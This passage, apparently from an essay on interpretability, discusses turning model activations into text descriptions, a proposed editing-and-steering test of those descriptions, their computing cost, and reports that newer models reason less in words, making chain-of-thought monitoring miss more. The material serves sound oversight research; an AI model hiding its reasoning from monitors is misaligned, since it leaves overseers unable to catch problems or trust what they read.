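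RECAP also requires someone to choose the facts in advance, which removes some of the advantage of free text. For instance, to make the waitress's uncertainty readable, a developer would have to decide before training that the model should track what people in a scene don't know.

Both repairs concern the accuracy of the content, so neither answers the main objection, which is that the text may not correctly describe what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld suggest testing the descriptions' claims about purpose with the method from the rhyme experiment. A researcher would edit such a claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. The claim remains unverified if the reconstruction stays the same. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the claim implies. The test is sensible, but a failure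 would be hard to interpret, since steering worked only about half the time even for a planned rhyme.

The computation NLAs require also limits their use. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, nevertheless considers it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect activations directly. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models put less of their reasoning into words, people who read only the written reasoning will miss more problems.
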